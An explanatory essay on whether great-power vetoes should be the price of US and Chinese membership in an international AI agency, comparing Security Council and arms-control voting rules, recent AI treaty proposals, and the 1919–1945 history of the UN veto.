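# Great-power vetoes as the price of United States and Chinese participation in an AI agency

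## What a veto is and why an AI agency raises the question

A veto is the power of one member of a body to stop a decision that otherwise has enough votes to pass. The best-known case is the United Nations Security Council, where the permanent five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) each hold one. They secured it in 1945, during the negotiations that created the UN. Proposals for an international agency to restrict or inspect advanced AI work have revived the problem that the veto addressed then, because the states such an agency most needs to bind, the United States and China, are also the best able to stay out. Either may refuse to join a body in which the other members can outvote it. A veto would remove that objection, but it would also let either state stop the agency from acting against it.

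The idea of a single powerful AI agency gained attention in spring 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI called for a superintelligence equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's working paper *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that within a year the search for one institution had faded, partly because of geopolitics, and predicted a patchwork of overlapping bodies instead. The veto question would still arise in every body with authority to bind the United States and China, and several draft AI agreements already assign vetoes.

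The United States and China matter to an AI agency partly because of their compute, the processing power on which developers train and run AI systems. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Geopolitics of AI* in October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Everyone else had some 18%, more than China, so chip counts alone would not make China indispensable. How Chinese developers use their share matters more. Poleg found in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that, as of August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all the estimated training compute behind the notable models in Epoch's database. The two countries' best models are also close in quality. The Next Web (2026) reported that in March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 on a widely used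 leaderboard and the best Chinese one 1,464. An agency that lacked either country would leave out a developer able to exceed whatever limit the members had accepted.

The United States has said openly that it does not want to be governed in this way. At a Security Council debate on AI in September 2025, it rejected "efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. China spoke there of accountability mechanisms and of grounding AI in international law. A year later the two governments set up a dialogue to exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits, along with a channel for reporting incidents; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official announcements, which are almost identical. President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add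 guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in the loop on major military AI decisions, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. None of these arrangements involves a vote. Each side can decline what the other proposes in a dialogue, so a veto becomes worth bargaining over only when a body can decide something against a member's wishes.

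### The Security Council rule

The United Nations Security Council has five permanent members and ten others that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, so those decisions bind even the states that opposed them.

Each member has one vote, and every decision needs nine votes in favour. Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* explains that a permanent member's "no" has no special force on procedural matters, where any nine votes are enough. On all other matters, the Charter requires the nine to include "the concurring votes of the permanent members", so a vote against by any of the five defeats the draft. A draft with fourteen votes in favour still fails if France votes against it. Elected members can block a decision only as a group, because seven of the fifteen members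 must withhold their support to leave fewer than nine votes.

States have disputed which matters are procedural. Some of these disputes have involved the double veto, in which a permanent member uses one veto to have a question classed as non-procedural and a second to defeat it.

An abstention does not count as a veto. The phrase "concurring votes" suggests that all five permanent members must vote yes, and the future permanent members gave the same impression in 1945, but the Council has not required this in practice. *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) recounts how the practice developed. In April 1946 the Soviet delegate said that voting against a draft resolution on Spain would block it, and he abstained. The Council adopted the draft. By the end of 1948 each of the other four had also abstained on a resolution that passed. The International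 Court of Justice endorsed the practice in 1971, reasoning that a permanent member can block a decision simply by voting against it. In 1973 the Council adopted resolution 344, on a Middle East conference, without a yes vote from any permanent member. All ten elected members voted for it, four permanent members abstained and China did not take part.

Abstention lets a great power allow a decision that it will not endorse, and the drafters of an AI agency's voting rule would have to decide whether they want that. If the rule requires a yes vote from both the United States and China, a decision fails whenever either government is absent, stays silent or cannot settle an internal dispute. If the rule requires only that neither votes no, one of them has to oppose a decision openly to block it.

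### Other ways to block a decision

People use the word "veto" for several different arrangements. The Security Council has a formal veto, which its founding treaty gives only to named states. Under unanimity, every member must vote yes, so the smallest member has the same blocking power as the largest. Positive consensus also gives every member a veto, but it is slightly looser because a decision passes unless a member objects, so staying silent doesn't block it.

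Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) reports that in a sample of 266 post-1945 organisations, around 35% required unanimity, 45% used majority voting and 20% used weighted votes. Smaller organisations and those concerned with security were the most likely to require unanimity. The overview is a self-described rough note that relies partly on conversations with language models, so its figures are best read as approximate. An AI agency with inspectors in data centres would resemble a security organisation, which suggests that members other than the United States and China would also want blocking rights.

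Weighted voting can produce a veto that no treaty article mentions. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in economic distress, votes depend largely on the size of a member's economy, and amendments need 85% of the vote. Any member with more than 15% can therefore block an amendment, and Forethought notes that only the United States can do so. In principle, a state can lose such a veto as its share of the world economy falls, but it has some protection because changes to the quotas that determine votes also need 85%.

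Some bodies mix these methods. ITER is an international project to develop fusion energy whose members include the United States, China, Russia, India and the European Union. It weights votes by contribution, which gives the EU 45% and any other member about 10%. But choosing the director-general, setting the budget, admitting members and amending the agreement all require unanimity. The United States and China therefore already belong to a technical body in which either can block the most important decisions. However, ITER is building a machine that its members want, and they can agree more easily because it does not police them.

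A state can also ignore a body's decision or leave the body. This is often the main source of a great power's influence, but it is not a veto. A veto prevents a finding that the state broke the rules, whereas a finding that the state merely defies still stands, and the other members can act on it. How well a state can withstand the consequences of defiance depends on its outside option, meaning what it can obtain by staying out of a body, leaving it or acting alone. A country with most of the world's AI compute has a very good outside option, which gives its demand for a formal veto some force.

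### The default outcome

A veto's effect depends on both who holds it and the default outcome, which is what happens if the members cannot agree. Two arms-control treaties set opposite defaults for the same decision, whether to send inspectors to a suspected site.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, votes to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. Stopping it requires three-quarters of all Council members to find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither the accusing state nor the accused state takes part in the vote.

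Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, an inspection needs at least 30 affirmative votes on a 51-member council within 96 hours of the request. Without them, preparations stop. So 22 members can prevent an inspection by voting no, abstaining or failing to turn up, whereas under the chemical weapons rule abstentions and absences favour the inspection.

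Negotiators called the two approaches "red light" (the inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it) and "green light" (it waits until the council approves). The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, a commentary on the treaty's verification rules, describes a long disagreement between the two camps. The United States wanted a red light because it feared that evidence would disappear while diplomats argued. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and Israel worried about harassment and spying, and wanted a green light with a two-thirds or three-quarters majority. The chair proposed approval by a simple majority, which on a council of 51 means 26 votes. The United States said it could accept this, but China's ambassador made clear that China could not sign, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997). After bilateral talks in August 1996, the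 United States accepted a threshold of 30. The two governments' final dispute was therefore over four votes, and neither had asked for a veto of its own.

The same treaty reverses the default once inspectors are on the ground. Under the text published by the CTBTO, the test-ban organisation, an inspection continues after the team's first progress report unless a majority of the council votes within 72 hours to end it. Drilling for samples, which is more intrusive, needs fresh approval. A treaty can therefore set a different default for each stage of an inspection.

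If an AI agency gave the United States and China a veto over every decision of its council, the veto's effect would depend on whether inspections needed the council's approval. If they did, China could keep inspectors out of a Chinese data centre with a single vote. If inspections proceeded unless the council stopped them, the only decision left to veto would be the decision to stop, and the United States could use its veto to keep an inspection of China going. The most extreme rule is negative consensus, under which a decision passes unless every member agrees to reject it, so no member can block it alone.

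The effect of a veto on training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, also depends on the default. A veto protects developers if they may proceed until the agency orders a halt, but if large runs need a licence, it lets each rival block the other's work. A government that insists on a veto without asking which default applies might be asking for the opposite of what it wants.

### What an AI agency would decide

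An agency with real powers would face at least eight kinds of decision. The test-ban treaty has close equivalents for most of them, and each has its own default.

| Decision | What the members would settle | If they cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| Setting compute limits | How much computing power a developer may use, or may use without a licence | The old limit stands, or no limit applies |
| Ordering inspections | Whether inspectors enter a particular site | The visit lapses, or it goes ahead |
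| Finding violations | Whether a member has broken its obligations | The suspicion stays unresolved |
| Imposing penalties | What an offender loses, such as votes, rights or access to chips | The offender loses nothing |
| Appointing the head | Who directs the staff and inspectors | The post falls vacant, or the incumbent stays on |
| Adopting a budget | How much the agency spends and who pays | Last year's budget continues, or the money runs out |
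| Admitting members | Which states may join | The applicant stays out |
| Amending the treaty | Whether the basic rules change | The existing text remains |

A great power might not want a veto over all eight, and a veto would do more damage over some than others. A veto over new members might do little harm if every state that matters has joined at the outset. A veto over compute limits could be crippling if developers learn to build dangerous systems with less computing power, because a state could stop the agency from lowering a limit that was gradually ceasing to restrict those systems. Even a veto over administrative matters such as appointments and budgets could be serious, because a state that can leave the agency without a director or money may not need to block inspections one by one.

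Existing treaties separate findings from penalties. After a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, every member receives the inspectors' report without a vote, and the Executive Council then considers whether anyone broke the rules. A veto at that later stage would prevent a verdict, but other governments would still have the report and could act on it.

Penalties complicate the question further because an agency may refer its gravest cases to another body. Members of the test-ban organisation can suspend an offender's rights, recommend collective measures and bring the matter to the United Nations. Earlier drafts specified the Security Council. The Acronym Institute reports that negotiators removed the reference after several states raised concerns about bias and the possible use of the veto there. Even if an AI agency gave no member a veto in its own council, any of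 the five permanent members could still block Security Council action on the hardest cases if the agency referred them there.

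## How current proposals for an AI body assign vetoes

The most detailed draft of an AI agreement would give a veto to both the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles under which the two states would lead a coalition to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published the draft in November 2025. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist. Other proposals give a veto to the United States alone, to every major state, or to nobody.

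### A council of two

The draft would ban the largest training runs and require monitoring of big clusters of AI chips. Day to day, a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would track chips, check how their owners use them and update the technical rules. An Executive Council would sit above it, with the United States and China as its first members. The Council could grow, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes it as "initially and perhaps ultimately" those two.

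Every "proactive" decision of the Council requires consensus, and if the members disagree, nothing changes. Each member can also veto any decision of the technical body. The United States and China would therefore each have a veto over compute limits, inspections, findings, the Council's penalties, the budget, the Director-General and the text of the treaty. The Council would be a two-key body, in which two rivals must agree before it can act. The governance article has no fallback budget and no rule for filling a vacant directorship, so a deadlock could leave the coalition without a budget or a Director-General.

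Other countries could request inspections and recommend amendments, and the Council could invite them to its discussions, but they would have no vote. An amendment would take effect once the United States and China agreed. France, Russia and the United Kingdom would lack the veto they have in the UN Security Council. If the Council later admitted them, each would gain a veto, because the consensus rule covers every member.

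The draft makes one exception for speed. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. For example, if a new method made training three times as efficient, the Director-General could cut the ceiling on training runs by two-thirds. If either government withheld approval, the old ceiling would return on the thirty-first day. The draft leaves unclear whether a member could use its general veto to end the change sooner.

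Scher and colleagues give three main reasons for this design. First, no agreement would work without both countries, so voting power should reflect their position. If the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. Second, having fewer members would make the rules easier to change. Third, requiring consensus would protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them.

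The drawback is that the same rule stops either government from tightening a limit alone. The paper cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a ceiling left unchanged for two years would allow systems that needed nine times as much computation when the ceiling was set. To slow this trend, the draft restricts research.

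For medium-sized training runs, the veto restrains developers instead. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of the computation used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in any member country need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Either side may withhold approval, so a Chinese inspector could stop a run at a British university.

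### A suspected training run in the United States

Suppose Chinese intelligence finds signs of a prohibited training run at an undeclared site in the United States. Under Article XI, China notifies the American government and informs the Director-General and the Council. The United States has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. If China finds the explanation unsatisfactory, it can ask the Council to help settle the matter and can request a challenge inspection. The Council has no deadline to answer.

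Article X requires consensus in the Council for the inspection, and the United States is half of the Council, so it can block the inspection. Articles III, X and XI don't include the UN Charter's rule of obligatory abstention, which bars a party to a dispute from voting on certain decisions about it. The inspections are modelled on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but a deadlock would keep the inspectors out instead of letting them in.

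If the United States agrees, it must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's call. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. Both governments must approve the inspectors, which gives the United States another chance to object, although lists drawn up in advance should limit the delay.

Even with full cooperation, the process could take six days plus the Council's deliberation time. By the paper's figures, a cluster equivalent to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach the 10²⁴ ceiling in about 28 hours, and a cluster a tenth of that size would reach it in under twelve days. Inspectors could arrive in time to interrupt the smaller cluster's run, but the larger cluster's run would already have passed the ceiling.

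Under Article XI, the Council must determine that a violation occurred before it can order extra monitoring, require a state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. That determination presumably counts as a proactive decision, so the United States could block it too. Although the American veto would keep the coalition's inspectors out of the building, China would still have its own evidence. The technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments, and members promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote surveillance.

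Article XII then allows a single state to act without the Council's prior approval if it has credible evidence that another state is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement. Article II presumes that unauthorised development beyond the limits has this aim, so China would not have to prove what the developers intended. The permitted measures range from economic and diplomatic pressure to force as a last resort. They must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must publicly explain them. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but China could block a finding that its response had gone too far, just as the United States could block the original finding against itself.

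Scher and colleagues defend this article by arguing that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires, and that openly stated consequences deter cheating. They hope the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before they act. The veto undermines that hope, because China has little reason to wait for a ruling that the United States can prevent. It could also leave China acting on secret intelligence instead of a report from inspectors both sides had approved. The best reply is that an innocent American government would want to admit the inspectors, since refusing would invite something worse than an inspection. The draft therefore relies on the threat of outside action to discourage vetoes, which works only if each side believes the threat and judges the evidence soberly.

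### An American majority

A second proposal gives the United States more than a veto. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a body that would build advanced AI as well as restrict it. The body, modelled on the international satellite organisation Intelsat, would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Members would need the body's approval for training runs above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the MIRI ceiling.

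The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply. Votes would be allocated by ownership, with the United States holding 52% and the other eight founders holding 15% between them. The plan reserves 10% for countries that accept limits on their own training runs and offers the remaining 23% to other investors in stages. Companies could buy shares but not vote.

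Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could pass or block any of them alone, even if the rest of the world cast its combined 48% of the vote the other way.

Major decisions include deploying a model, constraining the values that developers build into it, and amending the treaty. They need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States could also block any of these alone, but to pass one it would need almost 15 more percentage points of the vote and the agreement of five other founders. If the eight smaller founders held equal shares, five of them would bring the total to only about 61%, so the United States would also need votes from elsewhere. All nine founders together would have 67%, just enough to pass a decision. Any four of the smaller founders could block one, because only five would remain in favour.

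China could not block a two-thirds majority even if it held every vote outside the founding group, because those votes total 33%, slightly less than the share needed. MacAskill left China out of the founding group because he presumed the United States would not accept it there. The plan still encourages China to join as an ordinary member, and it denies Taiwan founder status partly to make that more likely. It offers China no veto in return for joining, but tries to make staying out less attractive by letting members cut China off from AI-related trade if they decide it is not in good standing.

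The draft treaty in the proposal's appendix is weaker than the main text. It requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions but omits the test of six founders. Without that test, the United States could amend the treaty alone if companies bought the whole 23%. Shares bought by companies carry no vote, so the voting shares would be 77% of the total, and the American 52% would amount to 67.5% of the votes. The same would be true at the start, before anyone had bought the 23%, unless unsold shares counted toward the total or the American vote was fixed at 52%.

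As a check that does not depend on voting, the plan would also give leaders of every founding country access to switches that could disable the project's data centres, so that the United States could not seize them after AGI arrived. Forethought concedes that the United States might reject this and suggests that each founder could instead control only its own chips. It defends the American majority as perhaps the best feasible arrangement if the United States would accept nothing less. MacAskill has since become more hesitant about the whole idea.

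The voting rule is a coherent way to bind American allies to an American project. But an agency meant to restrict both the United States and China needs both to take part, and the rule addresses only American participation. MacAskill acknowledges that an American project is less likely than a UN-led one to include China, and that China's absence could lead to racing or conflict.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a similar distribution of power through company law. Private companies would develop AGI, and foreign governments and citizens could buy shares in them, with each country perhaps limited to 20%. If the companies were American, the United States government could still block them from developing or selling a product. China would have a minority of the shares and control over sales in its own territory. Bostrom considers more inclusive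 bodies, such as a project run by the United Nations, but doubts that they would appeal to those now in power.

### A veto over new rules only

Drafters can also give several states a veto and narrow what it covers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes AI chips with a built-in processor that enforces an agreed set of rules. The chips would accept new rules only if every approver in a group, probably major states, had signed them digitally. Any approver could therefore veto a change. To make owners install the latest version, each set of rules would expire after a fixed period, such as three months, and a chip with expired rules would lock.

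Together, these features would give each approver a second and far more powerful veto. One state could shut down all the chips in the system by refusing to sign any update, and then demand concessions. A state that had secretly found a way round the controls on its own chips would be most tempted to do this. The proposal would let a majority of approvers extend the existing rules, so that one state could still block changes to the rules but could not stop the chips from working. In a group of three, however, any two could refuse an extension to put pressure on the third.

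An AI agency could adopt this division by requiring unanimity to change a limit but only a majority to keep an emergency limit in force. This would not help the MIRI draft as it stands, because its council has two members and a majority of two is both of them. The rule would need a council of at least three.

Tech Policy Press' *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* would give governments a veto only when the organisation it proposes defines basic ethical standards.

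### Proposals without a veto

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* rejects all great-power vetoes, although it comes from the same circle as the MIRI agreement and shares much of its text. It appears on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The draft gives each of the Executive Council's fifteen members one vote. The permanent five have reserved seats, and the other ten members serve two-year terms.

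A challenge inspection needs a majority of the Council, or eight votes. If China suspected the United States of violating this treaty, it would need seven other members to support an inspection, and the United States would have one of the fifteen votes. Appointing or removing the Director-General takes two-thirds, or ten votes if all members vote. The permanent five would be one vote short of blocking that decision. If all five stayed away, the other ten members would still make a quorum.

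An accused state could still delay an inspection, because it must approve the inspectors and open the site. The treaty also sets a different default for medium-sized training runs, which may go ahead if the agency does not respond within thirty days, although the agency can extend that deadline.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mainly analyses a system with vetoes, but it also contains the most persuasive argument against them: when every approver must accept a new rule, the one most tolerant of risk sets the level of risk for all. If four governments want to lower a training limit after an alarming discovery and a fifth thinks the danger exaggerated, the fifth can block the change. Each additional member with a veto makes it more likely that one of them will be unusually tolerant of risk, and the consequences of a mistake would not stay within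 that country's borders. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, add an argument from legitimacy. They want an international agency because they consider the technology too important to leave to a handful of companies or a few powerful states.

It would be hard to get powerful states to join an agency without vetoes. The chip proposal warns that a majority could write rules to slow the chips or models that one country mainly uses, or to force a leading country to share its technology. It predicts that major states would demand enough votes to block such rules. It also suggests that states might accept majority decisions if they were unsure which of them would be outvoted. The United States and China have little of this uncertainty, because their lead makes them the most likely targets. There is therefore a strong case that an agency would perform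 better without vetoes, but a weak case that both countries would join it.

A treaty could avoid the veto problem by having no council. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) proposes that member countries enforce a ban at home and respond to outsiders with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. Members would have no vote to block, but unless they created a way to settle disputes, each would have to judge for itself whether another had cheated. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) calls for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that do not require trust. If the brakes were automatic, a veto could block fewer decisions, although someone would still have to decide whether a warning sign had appeared.

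### What OpenAI left open

In May 2026, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member. Lehane compared the body to the IAEA and suggested building it by linking the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation with other countries' AI safety institutes, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026).

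The reported proposal did not cover seats, voting rules or vetoes, or whether the body's decisions would bind its members. American leadership could mean a chair with few powers, a majority like the one in MacAskill's plan, or a veto that China would not have. If the body could order inspections, its founders would have to settle all of these points before either government could judge what it was joining.

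In September 2026, The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* reported that the United States still saw no need for global controls, while China did not oppose international oversight within the UN framework.

### Who can block what

| Proposal | The United States alone | China alone | Other states | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | All Council decisions, all technical-body decisions and medium-sized training runs | The same | Nothing, unless they join the Council | Existing rules stand, inspectors stay out and medium-sized runs do not start; states may act alone |
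| Forethought, ordinary decisions | Everything | Nothing | Nothing, even if all of them unite | The proposal fails |
| Forethought, major decisions | Everything | Nothing | Any four of the smaller founders can block | The proposal fails |
| *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* | New rules, as an approver | New rules, if it is an approver | Any other approver can block new rules | A majority can extend the old rules; otherwise the chips lock |
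| If Anyone Builds It | No decision, but it can object to inspectors on its own territory | The same | Eight Council members can block an inspection; six can block the choice of Director-General | Inspectors stay out; medium-sized runs may start after thirty days without a reply |
| Bostrom, with American companies | Development and sales, as the host government | Sales in China | Sales in their own territory | The companies decide |
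| OpenAI's suggestion | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

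## How the great powers obtained a veto in 1945 and kept it in 1946

The United States turned down a veto a generation before it helped to create the one in the Security Council. In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson proposed a League of Nations with an Assembly of all its members and a smaller Council, on which the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Japan would sit permanently. Article V of the League's founding treaty, the Covenant, required every member present to agree to most decisions in both bodies, giving each of them a veto. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2023) counts 58 members with a veto in the Assembly and as many as 15 in the Council when the League was at its largest. The United States would have had a veto in both bodies, but its Senate rejected membership.

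### The Senate and the League

The Covenant was part of the Treaty of Versailles, which needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Senate defeated the treaty twice in November 1919. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center gives the votes as 39 to 55 for a version with fourteen reservations, or conditions on American consent, and 38 to 53 for the treaty without them. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had proposed the reservations. In March 1920 a majority voted for the treaty. *Senate Defeats Versailles Peace Treaty with a Vote of 49 to 35* (The New York Times, 1920) reports the count, which was seven votes short of two-thirds.

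Article V of the League Covenant gave every member a veto by requiring unanimity, so the common explanation that the Senate rejected membership because the League offered no veto can't be right as it stands. *Research note on the UN Charter*, a rough note by Van der Merwe and Hadshar based on about twenty hours of work, repeats that explanation. James quotes F. P. Walters, a historian of the League, who thought the unanimity rule was partly meant to head off opposition in the Senate.

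Lodge objected mainly to Article X, under which members agreed to protect one another's territory and independence against outside aggression. He warned that it would take away Congress's power to declare war. A veto could not block this duty, because it bound each member from the day it joined and required no later decision. The vetoes in the MIRI draft leave a similar gap, since they cover the Council's later decisions but not the ban on large training runs, which would bind the United States from the start.

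The votes on individual reservations suggest that senators instead wanted no obligation to defend other countries and the freedom to leave the League. In March 1920 they voted 54 to 26 to deny any obligation to defend other countries' territory with American forces or economic pressure, according to *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 261* in Voteview, a database of congressional votes. Voteview also records that four months earlier they had voted 50 to 35 to let Congress take the country out of the League by a concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature, and to make the United States the sole judge of whether it had met its obligations on leaving.

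Senator Wesley Jones of Washington went further and proposed forbidding the American member of the Council to consent to anything that might involve American forces until Congress had authorised it. The proposal assumed that the United States could withhold its consent, and concerned who would control that consent. It lost by 34 votes to 50, according to Voteview, and a Lodge proposal to keep questions of national honour and interest away from the Council lost by 36 to 56. The Senate therefore rejected some protections, and those it adopted concerned the country's obligations and Congress's power to end them. None of these votes was about acquiring a veto on the Council.

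The United States may even have been able to join on those terms. James reports that 35 of the 49 Republican senators were willing to support the Covenant if a statement made clear that Congress could require withdrawal. Wilson, who had suffered a stroke that October, would not consider such a statement. The United States stayed out even though membership would have given it a veto.

When the United States did not join, the League lost its main proponent and much of its economic weight. Walters asked what aggressor would fear League sanctions while the world's greatest markets stayed open. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League recommended sanctions but no military action, while the United States stopped military aid to both countries under its own neutrality policy. It is hard to say how much American membership would have changed, because the League also had too many vetoes. After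 invading Manchuria in 1931, Japan vetoed a resolution condemning the invasion, which it could have done even if the United States had been a member, and then left the League.

Wartime planners learned from the League that its successor needed to include the United States and have fewer vetoes. But Stalin demanded a broad veto in the new organisation, citing the League's expulsion of the Soviet Union for attacking Finland.

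### What Washington and Moscow required

In December 1943 Secretary of State Cordell Hull sent President Franklin Roosevelt a plan for a new security council. Procedural decisions would need a simple majority, and most others two-thirds. For disputes and the use of force, the plan offered a choice between a three-quarters majority and the unanimity of four permanent members: the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China. A state involved in a dispute would not vote on it. Hull's staff admitted they had not settled several crucial questions.

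The three-quarters option, which left out the veto, had little chance of adoption. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US Congress, quotes the historian Ruth Russell's explanation that the administration would not let an international body send American forces into some unknown future action without American consent. Officials also assumed that Congress would never agree to it. The planners expected members to supply the UN with substantial military forces, which a committee of the permanent members' military chiefs would help to direct. Under the Charter, only a Council decision could create a duty to fight, so the veto gave the United States control over the obligation that had alarmed the Senate in 1919.

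The Soviet Union wanted a veto with no exceptions, even over disputes to which it was a party. James points out that the United States and Britain could more easily accept a duty to abstain in such disputes because they would have many friends on the Council, while the Soviet Union would have none.

According to James, the leaders of all four powers wanted a veto in nearly all cases and disagreed only over abstention. James therefore rejects popular accounts, which tend to say either that Stalin forced the veto on reluctant Western governments or that it was mainly an American invention. The journalist James Reston wrote in 1946 that the Soviet government and the American Senate had both opposed weakening the veto and that no group of nations could withstand such a coalition.

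The disagreement over abstention lasted six months. At Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington where diplomats drafted the Charter in the autumn of 1944, the Soviet ambassador Andrei Gromyko rejected a compromise, and the published proposals left the voting rule blank. Stalin wrote to Roosevelt in December that abstention would set the great powers against one another. By then Roosevelt had his own doubts. In January 1945 he said he worried about what would happen if the United States had a quarrel with Mexico and the Council took it up without an American vote.

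The three leaders settled the matter at Yalta in February. Under the Yalta formula, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but may vote on sanctions or force. A permanent member that is not a party can veto either kind of measure. In Roosevelt's example, the United States could not have blocked a recommendation that it negotiate with Mexico, but it could have vetoed any attempt to make it comply. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted the formula the day after the Americans and British presented it.

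### The fight at San Francisco

Some fifty delegations met in San Francisco in April 1945 to complete the Charter. The smaller states complained that the veto contradicted the "sovereign equality" that the great powers had promised them during the war. Australia's Herbert Evatt, who led the opposition, objected more narrowly. He accepted a veto over military action because the great powers would do most of the fighting, but opposed "a veto on a talking match", meaning the Council's efforts to settle disputes peacefully. He also suggested that a proposal should fail only if three permanent members opposed it, or that a vetoed matter should pass to a regional organisation.

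In May the smaller states sent the sponsors a list of 23 questions about the veto. The answers exposed a split among the great powers. The United States had assumed that any dispute could at least be discussed, but on 1 June the Soviet Union announced that discussion also required unanimity. President Truman's envoy Harry Hopkins, who was in Moscow to talk about Poland, raised the matter with Stalin on 6 June. Stalin called it insignificant and immediately overruled his foreign minister, Molotov. The American Secretary of State, Edward Stettinius, believed that the San Francisco conference would have failed to create the United Nations if Stalin had backed Molotov. The United States was therefore unwilling to accept a veto over discussion, and the Soviet demand for unanimity was more flexible than Soviet diplomats had made it appear.

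With that settled, the great powers made no further concessions. They held to the Yalta formula and added that the veto would cover disputes over whether a question was procedural. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told the other delegations that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to say they had torn up the Charter. He then ripped up a copy of the draft and threw the pieces on the table. On another occasion he said that the United States could simply make an alliance with Britain and Russia.

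The smaller states did not test this threat, which may have been a bluff. The three largest powers could have fallen back on the alliance that was winning the war. The smaller states had no comparable alternative, since a security organisation without those three would have had few means to enforce its decisions. Australia's amendment to exempt the peaceful settlement of disputes from the veto failed. The committee then approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with Colombia and Cuba against. Fifteen delegations, almost a third of those present, abstained.

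The US Senate consented to the Charter on 28 July by 89 votes to 2. Truman later wrote that no arrangement without a veto would have passed. He had a stake in defending the result, but leading Republicans also valued the veto. Senator Arthur Vandenberg was pleased by how conservative it was "from a nationalist standpoint", and Lodge's grandson, Henry Cabot Lodge Jr., said his grandfather would have approved of the treaty.

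Even so, the contrast with 1919 does not isolate the effect of the veto, because other conditions had also changed. Roosevelt had put prominent Republicans in the American delegation, whereas Wilson had taken less influential ones to Paris. Both houses of Congress had endorsed a world organisation in 1943. The State Department had mailed more than 1.25 million copies of the draft proposals, and van der Merwe and Hadshar report that public support for the San Francisco conference reached 80% after Yalta. The Second World War had also discredited isolationism. The veto was probably necessary for the Senate's consent, given how far senators would otherwise have had to trust an untried body with American troops, but these other factors also helped a great deal.

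### Which parts were avoidable

James argues that the number of vetoes, their holders and their scope were all open to change until late in the negotiations. Van der Merwe and Hadshar consider the veto itself close to inevitable, because Congress insisted on one and the Soviet Union would have demanded the same. The accounts overlap, because James also concludes that there could have been no UN without vetoes for the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain.

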